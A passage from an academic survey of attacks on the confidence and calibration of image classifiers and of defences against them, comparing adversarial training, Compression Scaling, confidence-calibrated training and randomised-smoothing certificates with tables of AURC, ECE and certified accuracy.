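Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE on EfficientNetB0 with ordinary training and with AdvProp, and concluded that adversarial training brings no significant gain, but their table contradicts this at one radius. The table gives AURC times 1,000. Accuracy stayed at 77.67% with ordinary training and 76.56% with AdvProp.

| Attack | Radius | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
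|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| White-box | 0.00005 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| White-box | 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |
| Black-box | 0.0005 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |

A random ranking would score 223 for the ordinary network and 234 for AdvProp. In the white-box test at a radius of 0.0005, AdvProp's ranking was still clearly better than random, unlike the ordinary network's. At 0.005, AdvProp had lost this protection and reached 99% of its worst possible AURC. The black-box results followed the same pattern at radii ten times as large.

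Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that adversarial training fails because it concentrates on large perturbations that cross the decision boundary, and they suggest training with ACE or with smaller radii. The figures don't fit that explanation well. If training covered only large perturbations, small ones should remain effective, but adversarial training made the small ones much less effective and did not weaken the larger one.

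The choice of model offers a simpler explanation. Xie and colleagues designed AdvProp in 2019 to improve accuracy on ordinary images, not to withstand attacks. It sends clean and adversarial training images through separate normalisation layers, and the finished network uses only the layers for clean images. An ordinary robust ImageNet model would also have trained on perturbations of up to 4/255, about three times the radius of 0.005. The experiment shows that a mild form of adversarial training gives mild protection, but it provides little evidence about the models on RobustBench.

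### Defences against calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues compared nine defence and recalibration methods under the maximum miscalibration attack with random search. Two were their own:

- *Calibration Attack Adversarial Training* (CAAT) works like PGD adversarial training, but the training examples come from calibration attacks, so they keep the model's original label and change only its confidence.
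- *Compression Scaling* leaves the network alone and raises low confidences afterwards. It divides the confidence range into bins, assigns each bin a narrower range at higher confidence, and finds the temperature that moves each prediction to the matching place in its new range. If the range from 0.5 to 0.6 maps to 0.90 to 0.92, for instance, a confidence of 0.55 becomes 0.91.

The next table shows ECE after the attack. AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) is an existing defence that alters the output scores to mislead attackers who search by querying the model.

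| Defence | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | ResNet-50, traffic signs | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ViT, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 | 0.616 | 0.415 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 | 0.568 | 0.313 |
| CAAT | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 | 0.537 | 0.316 |
| Adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.519 | 0.229 |
| AAA | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
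| Compression Scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.137 | 0.068 |

Ordinary adversarial training protected calibration better than CAAT in all five cases, although CAAT trains on the type of attack used in the test. This is likely because CAAT's training examples are weak. They come from the PGD version of the attack, which was far weaker than random search on CIFAR-100, and the attack stops before the label changes. A network also classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so CAAT's training examples include almost no overconfident mistakes. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy more. On CIFAR-100, it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 88% to 79%, while CAAT reduced it to 84%.

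Compression Scaling has the best scores in four of the five columns, but it can't restore the ranking of predictions by confidence. In the earlier example, the attack leaves every correct prediction of the CIFAR-100 network at a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, for an ECE of 0.56. If Compression Scaling raises 0.5 to 0.9, the ECE falls to 0.21, close to the measured 0.218. Every wrong prediction still has a higher confidence than every correct one, so the AURC stays at its worst possible value, 0.37. As long as the new confidence ranges keep the order of the old ones, no threshold can separate correct from wrong predictions better than before. The method also assumes that the classifier is accurate and confident before the attack, and it would hide genuine doubt about hard images.

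AAA's results apply only to attackers who search by query. An attacker with gradients could work from the network's original scores.

Obadinma and colleagues also attacked three WideResNets from the CIFAR-100 leaderboard of RobustBench. The attack raised their ECEs from 0.137 to 0.248, from 0.190 to 0.209 and from 0.185 to 0.214. The largest increase was 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the undefended ResNet-50, even though the attack radius of 0.05 was larger than the 8/255 customary for such models. Obadinma and colleagues nevertheless call these models unsuitable for tasks that need good calibration, because they are badly calibrated even without an attack. Temperature scaling on clean images might fix some of this, but it would also enlarge the shifts an attacker can cause.

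### Training Dirichlet models on attacks

Kopetzki and colleagues trained their four Dirichlet models in three new ways, using PGD attacks on the label, PGD attacks on the differential entropy, or random noise. They tested the models with the randomised-smoothing certificates described earlier, to avoid using the same kind of attack as in training. The table shows the percentage of images with a correct and certified decision at $\sigma=0.1$, first for CIFAR-10 and then for house numbers.

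| Model | Ordinary training | Label attacks | Entropy attacks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 23.6 / 99.3 | 22.2 / 99.4 | 30.3 / 94.9 | 63.3 / 93.4 |
| PriorNet | 83.2 / 3.7 | 99.8 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 99.2 | 1.5 / 97.5 |
| DDNet | 63.7 / 27.9 | 49.0 / 45.4 | 37.1 / 81.5 | 68.6 / 86.3 |
| EvNet | 53.2 / 54.9 | 29.4 / 96.6 | 38.6 / 77.9 | 58.9 / 92.9 |

A detector that gives every image the same answer averages 50% over the two groups. PostNet, PriorNet and DDNet averaged between 47% and 61% after training on label attacks, and all four models averaged between 50% and 63% after training on entropy attacks. At $\sigma=0.5$, the models trained on entropy attacks gave practically every image the same answer, with PriorNet accepting them and the other three rejecting them.

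Training with random noise gave the highest averages, 76% to 78% for every model except PriorNet. But the certificate also adds random noise to each image, so these models were tested on the kind of images they had been trained on. The comparison therefore doesn't show that they would resist an attack on their entropy any better.

Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a model robust on either familiar or unfamiliar images, and that making it robust on both is hard. They also found that adversarial training made the predicted labels more robust but didn't make attacked images easier to detect by their entropy.

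### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because they use different metrics. ECE and the entropy span depend on the level of confidence, so an underconfident model, or a rescaling that raises every score, can do well on them while an attacker still controls the ranking. AURC and AUROC don't depend on that level, and the certificates depend on the threshold.

The choice of models explains at least as much. The two studies that tested RobustBench models both found high uncertainty on clean images and comparatively small shifts under attack. Galil and El-Yaniv tested a network trained for accuracy, and Kopetzki and colleagues tested models with a different kind of output. None of the four studies measured the AURC of a strongly robust classifier under an attack that reverses its ranking, which is the test most likely to settle the question. A fair test would need many gradient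 steps, since ACE's single step may be too weak against such a model.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* treats the attacker's change to an input as random, with a stated probability distribution, and derives one defence for training and another for prediction time. Its adversarially trained model performed disappointingly under the entropy attack, which suggests that measuring robust accuracy is a poor substitute for testing the uncertainty estimates directly.

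### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Some defences make confidence part of the goal. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-calibrated adversarial training*, teach the network to become less confident as a perturbation grows, so that a threshold can filter out attacked images. The training target for an attacked image mixes the true label with a uniform distribution:

$$t_k=\lambda(\delta)\,\mathbf 1[k=y]+\frac{1-\lambda(\delta)}{K}.$$

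The weight $\lambda$ is 1 for an unchanged image and falls to 0 as the perturbation approaches the training radius. With ten classes and $\lambda=0.2$, the target probability is 0.28 for the true class and 0.08 for each other class. Training on these targets is meant to keep confidence low for perturbations beyond the training radius and in other norms, which ordinary adversarial training doesn't attempt.

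The method comes with no proof for real networks, so the evidence that it protects them is only as strong as the attacks used to test it. It also does not defend against underconfidence attacks. A network that matched its targets perfectly would output the uniform distribution at the edge of the ball, so an attacker could make the system reject every image by perturbing each one that far. Such a network has a very large uncertainty span, as Ledda and colleagues measure it. Kopetzki and colleagues argue instead that a meaningless perturbation should change neither the label nor the model's ability to recognise foreign images.

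### Certified confidence and calibration

Randomised smoothing can also limit how far confidence moves. Let $\bar p$ be a class's average probability over many noisy copies of the image, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. After any perturbation of $L_2$ length $r$, that average stays between

$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p)-\frac r\sigma\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p)+\frac r\sigma\Big).$$

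With $\bar p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.25$, a perturbation of length 0.25 can move the average anywhere between 0.61 and 0.99. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, the guaranteed range is 0.24 to 0.9995, which is too wide to be of much practical use. Kumar and colleagues (2020) obtain tighter limits in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores rather than only their average.

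The guarantee holds against every attack within the radius, in both directions. But each prediction takes many noisy passes, and the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which is usually less accurate than the original. Kopetzki and colleagues add that certificates on softmax scores leave out epistemic uncertainty.

Obadinma and colleagues computed these lower limits for clean images and for their attacked versions and found no significant difference, although the smoothed classifier became less accurate. The limits probably changed little because the added noise masked much of the perturbation. The certificates for the clean images can't explain the result, because an $L_\infty$ perturbation of 0.05 can have an $L_2$ length of 2.8 even on a 32 by 32 image, and at $\sigma=0.25$ the guaranteed confidence is then almost zero.

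Emde and colleagues (2023) extend certificates from single confidences to worst-case limits on the calibration error of a whole test set. For the binary Brier score, if each confidence $p_i$ can only move between $l_i$ and $u_i$ and the labels can't change, a correct prediction contributes at most $(1-l_i)^2$ and a wrong one at most $u_i^2$. A classifier with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.9 on every image has a score of 0.09. With the range of 0.61 to 0.99 from above, no attack can raise it above 0.235. ECE is harder to bound because an attacker can move predictions from one bin to another, where their errors may add up or cancel out. These limits also have the drawbacks of smoothing, and they don't identify which predictions an attacker has changed.
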